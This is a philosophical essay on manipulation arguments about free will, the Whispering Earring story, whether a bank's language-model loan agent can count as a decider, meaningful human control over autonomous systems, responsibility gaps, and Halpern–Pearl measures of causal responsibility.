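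2. No difference between any case and the next can explain why he would be responsible in one and not in the other.
3. So he is not responsible in the ordinary case either, and nor is anyone else if determinism is true.

Mele's version uses only one comparison. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She uses her knowledge of the laws of nature and the complete state of her deterministic universe to create a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. *Zygote Argument Remixed* quotes Mele's description of the adult Ernie, who is mentally healthy, controls himself well, deliberates reliably and has no relevant compelled attitudes. The first premise is that Ernie is not responsible for anything, because of how his zygote came about. The second is that its origin does not differ significantly from that of an ordinary zygote in a deterministic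 universe. If both are true, determinism rules out responsibility.

*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) divides the replies into two groups. "Hard-line" replies reject the first premise and hold that the manipulated person is responsible. Michael McKenna, for example, reverses Pereboom's argument. He says that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to excuse the ordinary Plum, so if there is no relevant difference between the cases, she has no decisive reason to excuse the Plum whose brain the team has altered. "Soft-line" replies reject the second premise and look for a difference. Some theorists point to the manipulator. Others say that the manipulation bypassed the person's capacity to control her own mental life, an approach De Marco defends in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*. But bypassing cannot explain what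 is wrong in Ernie's case, because Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass.

Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, offers a soft-line reply to the case of the button by treating it as a deviant causal chain. He compares it to Peacocke's case of a neurophysiologist who stimulates a patient's brain to produce the movements the patient intends. Plum intends to make up his mind, and the team, intending him to settle on murder, stimulates his brain so that he does. In both cases, a person's intention leads to its result through the intentions of somebody else, who guarantees the outcome. Buckareff concludes that Plum did not act freely and did not even decide to kill White. An ordinary person in a deterministic world has no second agent in the chain, so the second premise is false.

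The comparison seems weaker than Buckareff thinks. Once Peacocke's patient has formed his intention, nothing else he does affects the movement. Plum still has to reason after the team presses the button, and with a pay rise he would have reached a different answer. Buckareff replies that the team controls the process because it guarantees the result. But it guarantees the result only in the actual circumstances, and any cause does that in a deterministic world.

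Eddy Nahmias suspects that people picture a more powerful team than Pereboom describes. They assume that if Plum had been kinder, the neuroscientists would have induced more units. Pereboom responds by stipulating that the equipment cannot produce more than 15 units, and insists that Plum is still not responsible. But this limit makes a considerable difference to attribution. If the team could always induce more units, the murder would follow the team's reasons rather than Plum's, just as the action would have followed Black's reasons if he had been forced to act. With the limit in place, the team's success depends on Plum's own reasons.

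With the limit, both parties meet both conditions. Plum and the neuroscientists both helped to cause the murder. It follows Plum's reasons within a certain range, and it follows the neuroscientists' reasons too, since they would have left the button alone if they had wanted White to live. It seems best to say that the neuroscientists decided that White would die and that Plum decided to kill her. These are different decisions, and one event can involve both. Similarly, Diana decided that the event would happen, and thirty years later Ernie decided to do what would bring it about. Plum and Ernie may still deserve little or no blame.

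Another pair of cases from Mele, which De Marco and Cyr also discuss, supports separating the decision from the blame. When Chuck was young, he enjoyed being cruel but had doubts about it. He deliberately overcame them and now enjoys killing people. Sally is one of the kindest people alive until psychologists erase her values in her sleep and implant Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, finds that the desire fits everything she now values, makes a plan and carries it out. Many people blame Chuck and not Sally, although the two may respond to reasons in the same way, so testing how each would respond today would not distinguish them. The difference is in how they came to have their values, which is a matter of causal history.

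Suppose that a freak electromagnetic storm changes Natalie in the same way that the psychologists changed Sally. There is now nobody else to whom we could attribute the killing that follows. If Natalie did not decide on it, nobody did, which is hard to believe of a killing that she considered and planned. And if Natalie decided, Sally presumably did too, since the same things went on in both their heads. De Marco and Cyr also mention versions in which chance leaves the manipulated person more than one possible choice. She still seems blameless in them, so determinism is probably not what troubles people about manipulation.

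Oisín Deery and Nahmias use the interventionist theory of causation to try to identify the source of a decision. On their view, the source of a manipulated person's act lies outside her, in the manipulator's intentions, but determinism alone does not put the source of anyone's act outside that person. Their account relies on invariance, which is roughly how well a causal link holds up when other things change. Tierney and Glick object in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood* that invariance has two forms, which can point to different sources. They argue that any way of choosing between the two either assigns responsibility to the wrong people or gives up the reply to manipulation arguments. If they are right, interventions can show that both Plum and the team were causes, but not which of them was the source.

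### The Whispering Earring

In *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander tells a story, known as *The Whispering Earring*, about advice that serves only the person who receives it. A magic earring first whispers to its wearer, "Better for you if you take me off." If she ignores this, it never repeats the suggestion, but from then on it advises her whenever she makes a decision. Its advice is always better than anything she would have thought of, and it aims only at what will make her happiest, even if that means doing her job badly and going home to bed.

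The earring first advises on major decisions, then on small ones such as what to have for breakfast. Eventually it gives commands to individual muscles in a language of hisses and clicks, which the wearer learns to obey by reflex. The records cover 274 wearers, none of whom regretted taking its advice. They usually ended up rich and much loved, with large, happy families. But the priests who prepared their bodies for burial found that the neocortex had wasted away, while the parts of the brain that govern reflexes had grown. A sage tries the earring on, questions it for two hours, takes it off and recommends locking it in the deepest vault.

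One can argue that the decisions remain the wearer's, because they follow what is good for her rather than anyone else's goals, and would change if what is good for her changed. She also chose to keep the earring on after a fair warning. People already leave most of the details of their actions to processes they don't control. One reader commented under the story that he would never catch a ball using only the conscious thinking he regards as himself. Readers who debated the story in 2026 went further, arguing that if a wearer's neocortex has gone and she still loves her family and pursues her old ambitions, her memories and values must be stored somewhere, and the earring is the only candidate. On this view the decisions are hers because she has moved into the earring, much as someone might survive having her mind copied onto a computer.

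The opposing argument is that the earring replaces the wearer's way of reaching decisions with a better one. If the world chess champion started copying an engine's moves, he would win more games but do less of the playing himself. The moves would serve his goal of winning, but the engine would have chosen them. In some Greg Egan stories, people have a jewel in their heads that learns to give the same responses as their own brains. The earring instead gives advice that is always better than what the wearer would have come up with. It also seems to have a mind separate from the wearer's, since the sage can hold a conversation with it.

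The argument from survival depends on details that the story leaves open. If the earring holds a copy of the wearer's mind that goes on deliberating, the decisions could be hers on either account. But an adviser, such as a good butler, can predict what would please someone without containing a copy of her mind. Some participants in the 2026 debate compared the earring to medication that helps people with attention disorders do what they already want to do. That comparison doesn't fit well either, because a pill may help someone start writing a letter but doesn't tell him what to write.

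Another problem with the first argument is that serving a wearer's happiness is not always the same as following her reasons. She may have reasons that have nothing to do with her happiness, such as a promise to a dead friend. If breaking the promise would make her happier, the earring will presumably tell her to break it, and that decision would not follow her reasons. Defenders of the argument can reply that the story also describes the muscle commands as serving whatever goals she has at the time. But after she has taken the earring's advice for twenty years, its decisions may have produced those goals, in the way that people come to prefer the holiday they think they chose.

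The absence of regret proves little for the same reason, and the records are also puzzling. According to them, everyone who disobeyed the earring regretted it. Every long-term wearer disobeyed its first piece of advice, which was to take it off, so on a literal reading all of them regretted keeping it on.

That first refusal is the one decision in the story that is certainly the wearer's own. For a while afterwards, she still hears each suggestion and can turn it down, so her judgement is still one of the causes of what she does. One reader proposed wearing the earring for a day or two each week and taking it off at once if it recommended something he could see no plausible reason for. He would still be making decisions under that policy, though with a very good adviser. A wearer who moves by reflex does not judge the suggestions before acting on them. By the end she has stopped deciding,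 though the change is gradual and any date given for it would be arbitrary.

Another reader didn't see why it matters *who* lives a successful and happy life, as long as someone does. Scott Alexander asked in reply whether she would swallow a worm that ate her brain, took over her goals and lived much the same life, only better. Someone could answer yes and still agree that the worm would be making the decisions, because whether it is good to hand over one's decisions is a separate question from whether one has done so.

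Some goals can't be delegated. As another comment under the story pointed out, a person who wants to solve a Sudoku puzzle herself gains nothing from being told the numbers. The earring can serve that goal only by leaving the thinking to her.

### A guardian and a child

A more realistic case supports the same conclusion. A guardian is choosing a school for a six-year-old boy who has trouble hearing. She picks a small school with quiet classrooms, and would have picked a different one if his hearing had been good. Her decision follows the boy's interests closely, and would follow them if they changed, but nobody would say that he chose the school.

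A tracking theorist could reply that a young child has interests but few settled reasons for a decision to track. We can instead take a woman who spent her life refusing risky treatments and is now unconscious. Her guardian would accept the risk if the choice were about the guardian's own treatment, but refuses an operation because she would have refused it. The refusal follows the woman's reasons, and the guardian would have consented if she had valued a longer life above all else. Respecting her values in this way is the most that anyone can do for her, but the guardian still made the decision, because she never considered this operation.

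Bishop makes a similar point about Peacocke's neurophysiologist in a passage Buckareff quotes. Even if the neurophysiologist has a general policy of matching the patient's intentions, it is still up to him how the patient's body moves. By the same reasoning, a guardian's policy of serving the child leaves it up to her how to serve him. Buckareff and Bishop do allow for shared responsibility when the helpers have pledged themselves to the other person's goals. They also see no threat in a prosthetic device that only replaces damaged pathways in someone's brain, since it lets the person finish her own deliberation, whereas a guardian deliberates for the child.

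Suppose the boy is now fifteen. He visits two schools, compares them and tells his guardian which one he wants. She signs the form because the school won't accept his signature, and she would have signed for either school. He has made the decision, and her signature is like that of the loan officer who signs everything. She may be as devoted to his interests as she was nine years earlier, but this time his own judgement settled the question.

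### Requiring both

The cases of the guardian, the earring and Frankfurt's Black support a causal condition, since in each one a simple tracking test picks out someone who did not settle the matter. The case of the officer who signs everything supports a tracking condition, at least for anyone tempted to treat every necessary signature as a decision. So does the case of the officer whose finger jerks onto the approval key, because her alarm would have made her press it even for a file she ought to refuse.

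A natural view combines the two conditions. On this view, a decision belongs to someone if her own deliberation about the question helped to produce it, and if the process that actually produced it would have responded to her reasons. This gives the right answer for Jones, for the child at six and at fifteen, and for the loan officer whenever she is at her desk. Like Fischer and Ravizza's account, it doesn't require the person to respond to *every* good reason.

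Both Plum and the neuroscientists meet the combined condition, as do Diana and Ernie. People often share decisions, though anyone who thinks that every decision has exactly one decider will object to counting both parties. Manipulators are not usually trying to share a decision, but the condition alone cannot distinguish them from partners. To do that, we have to ask where a person's reasons came from and whether the other party would have overridden them.

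A more serious difficulty is that sometimes nobody meets the condition. Nobody, including the officer on leave, deliberated about the applicant whose loan the program approved. We could relax the causal half of the condition and accept earlier deliberation about a general policy, since the officer once considered how much weight to give to income and debts. But the earring's wearer also once adopted a policy of doing whatever it whispered, and the relaxed condition should not make her the decider of everything that followed. Unlike the wearer, the officer weighed the considerations that later settled the case, so earlier deliberation might count only if it dealt with those considerations.

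That would make the program's approvals the officer's decisions, even while she is on leave. It would not cover a credit model that approves a loan because of a pattern it found in the data and that no one at the bank has ever thought about. In that case, either nobody made the decision or the model did.

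## Whether an AI system can be the decider, and when its users keep control

If nobody at the bank has ever thought about the pattern its credit model uses to approve loans, the model is the only remaining candidate for the decider. It isn't a strong one, since it just turns an applicant's details into a score and approves anyone who scores above a threshold. A better candidate is a language-model agent, a program that combines a text-generating model with tools for acting on what the model writes. Suppose the bank gives such an agent its lending policy and a queue of applications. The agent reads the payslips, writes to employers to confirm them, asks applicants for missing documents, and approves or refuses each loan. Nobody at the bank looks at a file unless a customer complains.

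The agent may be making decisions that still belong to people at the bank, because a decision can have more than one decider.

### Choice as the best explanation

The philosopher Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that an AI system could have free will in the everyday sense that judges and social scientists rely on. It would have to meet three conditions:

1. It pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
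2. It sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
3. Those states make the difference to what it does.

List checks the conditions using a method from Daniel Dennett. We ask whether treating the system as an agent that chooses explains its behaviour better than treating it as a mechanism. Political scientists explain votes by assuming that people compare the parties and pick one, and they could not explain votes by describing neurons instead. Similarly, the bank may be able to explain the agent's letter to an employer only by saying that the agent was checking a suspicious payslip.

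The second condition seems to rule out computers that run deterministic programs. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. "The agent has read a file that shows a steady income" is true of a vast number of circuit states. Some of these may lead to an approval and others to a request for another payslip. At the level of reading files, both options are open, even if the exact state of the circuits determines which one the agent takes. List says the same about people and their brains, so anyone who thinks human freedom requires more, as Chisholm did, will not accept this for machines either.

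For the third condition, suppose the agent represents a payslip as forged and refuses the loan. The representation made the difference if the agent would not have refused without it and would still have refused with it in similar circumstances. These two requirements closely resemble Nozick's pair of conditionals, except that the action must track a state of the system rather than the truth.

List argues that we should attribute free will to a system only where describing it as making choices explains more than describing it as a mechanism. This answers the objection that his conditions may seem too easy to meet, since we can also describe a thermostat as choosing to switch on the heating. A mechanical description explains a thermostat or a simple chess program just as well. The same is true of the credit model if its formula fully explains each score, but the loan agent is harder to describe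 that way.

Whether the agent has beliefs is disputed. Language models can give different answers to the same question when the wording changes, which suggests that the answers don't express stable beliefs. Against this, List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that a system trained only to predict text might develop beliefs because they help it predict. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models contain representations of where places are and when events happened, and that these remain stable when the wording changes. This is evidence of something like a map, but it doesn't show that the model has stable goals, or that the map makes the difference to what an agent built on the model does. To test whether the map makes that difference, one would have to alter the representation and see whether the behaviour changed.

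Using the best available explanation as the test creates another problem. If engineers discovered a short mechanical account of everything the loan agent does, the agent would lose its free will by List's test, although nothing about it had changed. List can avoid this by treating a good explanation only as evidence of a real capacity, an option he leaves open. But then our inability to explain a complicated program in any other way is fairly weak evidence, because it may only reflect how little we know about it.

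### Five ways of being more or less an agent

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes agency as a profile with five dimensions instead of looking for a single test. One system can therefore rank higher on planning and another on autonomy. The table applies his dimensions to the bank's two systems.

| Dimension | What it measures | Credit model | Loan agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many situations, despite disturbances | None, like a pocket calculator | Yes, since it tries another route when an employer doesn't reply |
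| Autonomy | Starting activity unprompted, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | None | Some, since the bank starts it but does not prompt each step |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else stepping in | None if an officer must sign | Considerable, since its approvals release money |
| Planning | Making choices that depend on one another, over a long period | None | Some, within a task |
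| Intentionality | Acting for reasons that the system can reflect on and revise | None | Disputed |

Dung says language models lack autonomy and efficacy unless someone augments them, because they wait for a prompt and produce only text. This fairly describes a plain chatbot, but an agent that can send letters and move money is augmented in the way he has in mind.

Intentionality is the dimension closest to the philosophers' notion of deciding. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can consider its reasons as reasons, endorsing some and rejecting others. A language model can write paragraphs about its reasons, but Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, quotes a warning from Fazl Barez and colleagues that a model's written reasoning can look convincing without reflecting how the model reached its answer. People can also explain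 themselves inaccurately, like the participants who explained choices they had never made, so an inaccurate explanation does not by itself prove that a system lacks reasons. A better test would be to change a step in the written reasoning and see whether the agent then reaches a different answer. If it never does, the reasoning is an effect of the decision or a by-product, not a cause.

Not every dimension matters for deciding. Dung accepts that a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, lacks efficacy. Yet she can decide whether to have an operation as well as anyone can. So the bank can't show that a system makes no decisions just by pointing out that an officer has to carry them out. Dung also sets no score above which a system counts as a decider, and he doesn't need one to compare kinds of agency.

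### Breaking ties and working for people

Danielle Swanepoel and Daniel Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, argue that current AI lacks one mark of agency. They hold that a person with equally good reasons for two options can create a reason for one of them by an act of will, whereas an AI system only has mechanisms for breaking ties. Suppose the bank has money for one more loan, and a baker and a florist have equally strong applications. The loan officer might commit herself to supporting bakeries, and so give herself a reason to choose the baker. A program might draw a random number or take the first name on the list.

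A language-model agent breaks ties through tendencies it acquired in training, often with some randomness in how it picks its words. It could also write "favour bakeries" in its notes and follow the note next week. This would look like a commitment from the outside, and it is unclear what more the officer does. Nozick's worry that assigning weights to reasons may be merely arbitrary applies to both the agent and the officer. Even if Swanepoel and Corks are right about ties, most loan applications are not ties, and someone who always tossed a coin between equal candidates could still decide all the other cases.

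Sven Nyholm (2018) doubts that machines act on their own. In a passage that List quotes, Nyholm says we should see them as partners in collaborations in which people start, supervise and manage what the machines do. List replies that a system that waits for instructions may still choose once it is active, much as a hibernating animal is still an agent. He also imagines a military drone that guards a coast for a long time and responds to threats nobody specified in advance.

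Being started by someone else seems a poor reason to deny that a system decides, since a surgeon also waits for a patient to come to her. Supervision matters more. "Collaboration" is a good description when an officer reads each of the agent's files and corrects it, but if nobody looks unless a customer complains, people have started the agent's work and are hardly supervising it. So Nyholm's premise is true of only some uses of the same program.

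The loan agent may therefore count as a decider on List's conditions, if it has stable beliefs and goals that make a difference to what it does. Like the guardian who chooses a school for a child, it would decide each case to serve someone else's aims. Being a decider would not be enough to make it morally responsible. List thinks moral responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought, which animals arguably lack even though they can choose.

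### Two conditions for human control

The people whose aims the agent serves may want control over it as well as good service. In debates about weapons that select and attack targets without further human input, governments and campaigners have asked for "meaningful human control", the kind of control people are supposed to need over an automated system to remain responsible for what it does. Having a person present isn't enough. Someone who only presses a button when a light comes on is part of the process, but she has no more control than the loan officer who signs everything.

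In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions for such control. They adapt both from Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control, treating the people and the machine together as the mechanism that leads to the act.

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
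- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for them.

Tracking has a factual part and a practical part. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use Nozick's conditionals for the factual part. For example, if children were present at a target, the system would detect them, and if none were, it would not report any. For the practical part, the system must act differently when the facts give people a reason to change their plans.

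A system can pass the tracing test and fail the tracking test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave the right answers only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Suppose a farmer uses the program to open a gate for his dogs, knowing about the snow and accepting that any accident will be his fault. The gate's behaviour traces back to him, but it does not track his reasons, because it depends on the snow rather than on whether the animal is a dog.

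Tracking can also succeed when tracing fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business. The commanders know that they are responsible but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Tracing fails because nobody both understands the weapon's limits and recognizes their own responsibility for its use. If we add that the weapon happens to be operating in terrain it handles well, where it would hold fire whenever the commanders had reason to want that, tracking would succeed, at least for that operation.

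Tracing explains why the person in control need not be the last one to act. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Similarly, a pilot who finds she cannot override a collision-avoidance system may be responsible if she neglected to check it before take-off. If the designers made that check impossible, they may be responsible instead.

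Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, insist that a person must approve every attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, since a person can control something from a distance in space and time. But they doubt that careful planning alone is enough under present conditions. A general would have to judge, among other things, how well the weapon can follow the laws of war in that place, whether the enemy could take it over, and whether her staff could switch it off in time. Simplifying the surroundings can also improve tracking. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might remain under control on a road without them. The bank could likewise limit its agent to small loans for people with a single employer.

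### From turning the wheel to obeying the law

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons but do not specify whose. The reasons can be those of drivers, designers, managers or legislators. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges reasons on a scale by how closely each one bears on what the system does. When a car steers right, the driver's most immediate reason may be her intention to steer right, followed by her more remote intentions to leave the motorway, get home and sleep well before work. Society's general norms and values are more remote still, and reach the car through traffic laws and road design. The immediate reasons are usually simpler and belong to drivers, while the remote ones often belong to companies and governments.

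Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road, and the driver died. The car responded to his immediate intentions, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car had no way to act on that intention once he stopped paying attention. It could have been designed, for example, to slow down and pull over when he ignored its warnings. Tracing may have failed too, since the driver may have had no training for this kind of car, and the name "autopilot" may have led him to expect too much of it.

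The scale helps us attribute decisions by separating questions we might otherwise confuse. When the loan agent refuses an applicant with large debts, the refusal may follow the bank's policy on debt and the legislature's rules on responsible lending. It doesn't follow anyone's immediate intention to refuse *this* applicant, because nobody had one. So the bank can decide what kind of person gets a loan, while the agent, if anyone, decides to refuse this applicant.

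The scale does not determine which reason should take priority when two conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest, as an example, that a car should follow an immediate reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more remote one. Kozlovski recounts their story of Lucy, who takes over the steering of her automated car and fails to slow down for an obstacle. The car takes back control because her safety is the more remote reason. The rule works well in this case, but less well for someone who breaks the speed limit to get a dying friend to hospital. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track.

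### Good reasons or actual reasons

Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that "reasons" here can mean normative or motivating reasons. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act. A motivating reason is what moves a person, which on Davidson's view is a desire together with a belief. Someone who wrongly thinks it will rain has a motivating reason to take an umbrella but no normative one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write about intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks this focus is a mistake. An addict who cannot stop taking a drug acts on his motivating reasons all the time. He lacks control because he cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping, which is the failure that accounts like Fischer and Ravizza's address.

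Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war, knowing exactly what it will do. They say that both conditions hold because the weapon responds to her reasons, bad as they are. If tracking requires good reasons, as Veluwenkamp proposes, the weapon fails the tracking condition, yet the attack is clearly her decision. Kozlovski adds the case of a man who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. He has strong reasons not to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse.

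Veluwenkamp finds a second problem in the normative reading. Some moral theories hold that all reasons are agent-neutral, which means that a reason for one person is equally a reason for everyone. On classical utilitarianism, for instance, the only moral reason to do anything is that it increases happiness, and this reason belongs to nobody in particular. His argument then goes as follows:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
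2. Tracking is supposed to help by identifying the people whose reasons the system follows.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the operator's reasons are the same as the designer's, so tracking cannot distinguish between them.
4. Therefore, meaningful human control, as its defenders present it, conflicts with these moral theories.

Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders could reject agent-neutral theories, but many people accept some version of them. They could switch to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but would then lose the support of the theories about addicts and hypnosis. Or, as he prefers, they could use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, and tracking only to judge whether the system behaves well.

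His proposal is a sensible account of responsibility, and it is right about the unlawful attack, which traces back to the commander. But motivating reasons seem better for determining who *decided*, as they did for the embezzling clerk. An operator and a designer may have identical moral reasons, but if only a change in the operator's actual priorities would change what the system does, the system follows her and not the designer.

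### When reasons leave the choice open

Even a system that tracked someone's reasons perfectly would face cases that those reasons do not settle. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination. He takes an example from Joseph Raz, in which a person must choose permanently between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better. But they do not seem equally good either, because if they were, a small rise in a lawyer's pay would make law the obvious choice, and it would not. Kozlovski thinks such cases are common in organisations. When soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages, a commander might reasonably negotiate with them or punish them, and no calculation shows which is better.

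Kozlovski argues that existing proposals for tracking do not handle these cases. Restricting a system to normative reasons doesn't help, because those are the reasons that fail to settle the matter. Having engineers set moral limits in advance on the situations a system may deal with doesn't help either, because hard choices remain within the limits. He also objects that the proximity scale gives each reason a number, as if all reasons had a common unit. That objection seems mistaken, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that only the relative position of reasons matters, and being closer to an action is not the same as being weightier. But Kozlovski's conclusion still holds, because the scale doesn't help when two conflicting reasons are equally close.

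Tracing is also harder in such cases. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to one patient when it could just as reasonably have recommended another. The doctor asks why, and the system gives the first patient's age as the reason. Age may be a good reason to choose the first patient, but it doesn't explain why she should have the organ *rather than* the second, whom other reasons favour. The doctor can't properly answer for the choice, even with an accurate account of the factors the system used.

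In these cases a tracking account cannot identify a decider. If the bank's reasons permit a loan to either the baker or the florist, a system that follows them could choose either one. We have to ask the causal question of who or what settled the matter. If the system picked the florist and nobody noticed there was a choice, the bank did not decide between the two. Kozlovski mentions a proposal that systems should make no recommendation in such cases. This would leave the choice to a person, who could acquire a reason for one option by committing herself to it, as Ruth Chang describes. It would also make the system much less useful if hard choices are as common as Kozlovski thinks.

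### Whether anyone is responsible

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. But a machine that changes its behaviour through experience may do something neither could have foreseen or prevented. It would be unfair to blame them, and blaming the machine makes little sense. According to Veluwenkamp, Robert Sparrow used a similar argument against autonomous weapons in 2007. Sparrow found that none of the candidates he considered, the programmers, the commanding officer and the weapon itself, could suitably be held responsible. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death.

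Kozlovski discusses Kevin Baum and colleagues' office version of the problem. Herbert, who makes a company's hiring decisions, rejects an applicant called April because an accredited system recommends it. The system is biased against Black women, but it gives no reasons for its recommendations, and Herbert has good grounds for trusting it. He isn't to blame, because he could not have known about the bias, and he can't explain why the system recommended rejecting April. The discrimination doesn't express his values either. Of these three senses of responsibility, Kozlovski treats the last as the one that concerns who made the decision. Herbert decided to follow the recommendation, but he does not seem to have decided to discriminate.

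Veluwenkamp names several philosophers who deny that there are such gaps: Sebastian Köhler and colleagues, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, and Daniel Tigard. Tigard argues that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. The most direct way to deny the gaps is to reject Matthias's assumption that people are responsible for an outcome only if they can predict it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a relevant example, although they don't use it to deny the gaps. If you settle an important matter by tossing a coin, you can't predict or control how it lands, but others can still hold you to account for the result, and you can't blame the coin. Similarly, a company that knowingly uses a machine it can't predict has chosen to take a risk and is responsible for what follows.

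This reply is convincing when people know roughly what could go wrong, as someone who tosses a coin knows both possible results. It is less convincing for Herbert, who had no reason to suspect the system. A denier can say that if nobody was careless, what happened to April was an accident, like a crash caused by a hidden fault in well-maintained brakes. But unlike the victim of such a crash, April had her application rejected, and she can reasonably expect the company to tell her why. Perhaps the designers or the accrediting body should have tested for bias, in which case someone is responsible after all and the difficulty is finding out who. Veluwenkamp separates these two worries, noting that the right people may be responsible even when nobody can identify them.

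A responsibility gap is also different from the lack of a decider. The drunk driver is responsible for a crash he never decided on. If the loan agent meets List's conditions but has no capacity for moral thought, it could decide to refuse someone without being responsible for the refusal. Accepting machines as deciders therefore does not close the responsibility gap. If the agent refuses applicants for a reason nobody at the bank knows about, the bank can name the agent as the decider and still have no one who can answer for the refusals. Tracing would require the bank to have someone who understands the agent's limits, and knows she will have to answer for them, before it gives the agent any files.

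## Measuring how much each party contributed to a decision

A bank that uses a credit model and a loan officer to decide on loans may want to know how much each contributes to the decisions. Tracing can identify a person who must answer for the loans, but her judgement may have made no difference to most of the decisions. Computer scientists and engineers have proposed several ways to measure a party's contribution to a single outcome or its average contribution over many decisions.

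### When either of two causes would have been enough

The simplest method is the but-for test, which counts a party's choice as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when each of two parties did enough to bring about the outcome alone. Suppose large loans need separate approvals from the officer and the model, and both refuse an applicant with heavy debts. If either had approved, the other would still have blocked the loan, so by the but-for test neither refusal was a cause. Lewis's method of tracing the steps between a choice and its outcome doesn't help, because neither refusal stopped the other from taking effect.

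Two computer scientists, Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed a definition of actual causation, which is causation between particular events, that can handle such cases. They describe a situation with structural equations, each of which gives the value of one factor in terms of others. For the large loans, one equation would be "the loan goes out if the officer approves and the model approves". In words, one event is an actual cause of another if it meets four conditions:

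1. Both events happened.
2. There is some way of setting the other factors under which the second event would have depended on the first.
3. With the first event in place, that setting would not have prevented the second event, even if we return any of the factors on the path between them to their actual values.
4. The first event contains no idle parts, such as a sneeze that accompanied it.

If we set the model's answer to "approve", the outcome depends on the officer's answer, so her refusal was a cause. By the same reasoning, the model's refusal was also a cause.

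The third condition is needed for cases like one that Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* takes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle would have depended on Billy's throw, so the second condition alone would make his throw a cause. But his rock never actually hits the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and imagine that Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives even though Billy throws, so his throw fails the third condition.

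We get this result only if our equations include a variable for whose rock hit the bottle. If they include only the two throws and the bottle, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable and both throws count as causes. Halpern and Pearl accept that every causal claim is relative to a model, and that closely related models can lead to different answers. Their definition has changed several times. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account and compares twelve formal definitions, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's latest. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) considers a version that accounts for what is normal or typical, since this affects what people call a cause.

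### From causes to degrees

Actual causation is all or nothing. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, each of the eleven voters is a cause of the victory, and so is each of the six who vote for the winner in a 6–5 election. Chockler and Halpern think that a voter is less responsible in the first election than in the second. They define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on it. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides before one voter's choice became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In the 6–5 election no other change is needed, and each of the six has degree 1. The five who voted for the loser have degree 0, because they did not cause the victory. When the officer and the model both refuse a large loan, each has degree 1/2.

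These degrees measure how close each party came to being decisive, and they don't have to add up to 1. They add up to 6 in the 6–5 election and to 11/6 in the 11–0 election, so a bank could not use them to divide a compensation payment without a further rule.

Chockler and Halpern point out that low degrees of responsibility can be a sign of a safe system, because no single component's failure would change the result. If three reviewers can each block a loan and all three object, each has degree 1/3 for the refusal, and the bank is still protected if two of them miss the problem. But adding reviewers for safety also makes each of them less responsible for the refusals they agree on.

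The degree of responsibility doesn't depend on what people knew, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame. This is the average degree of responsibility a person's act would have across the situations she thought possible beforehand, weighted by how likely she thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets. He has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0. If each thinks he is as likely as the others to have the live bullets, each has degree of blame 1/10. A doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug may have degree of responsibility 1 but no blame, if he had no idea that it was dangerous. A court might instead judge him by what he should have known, and his degree of blame would then be high.

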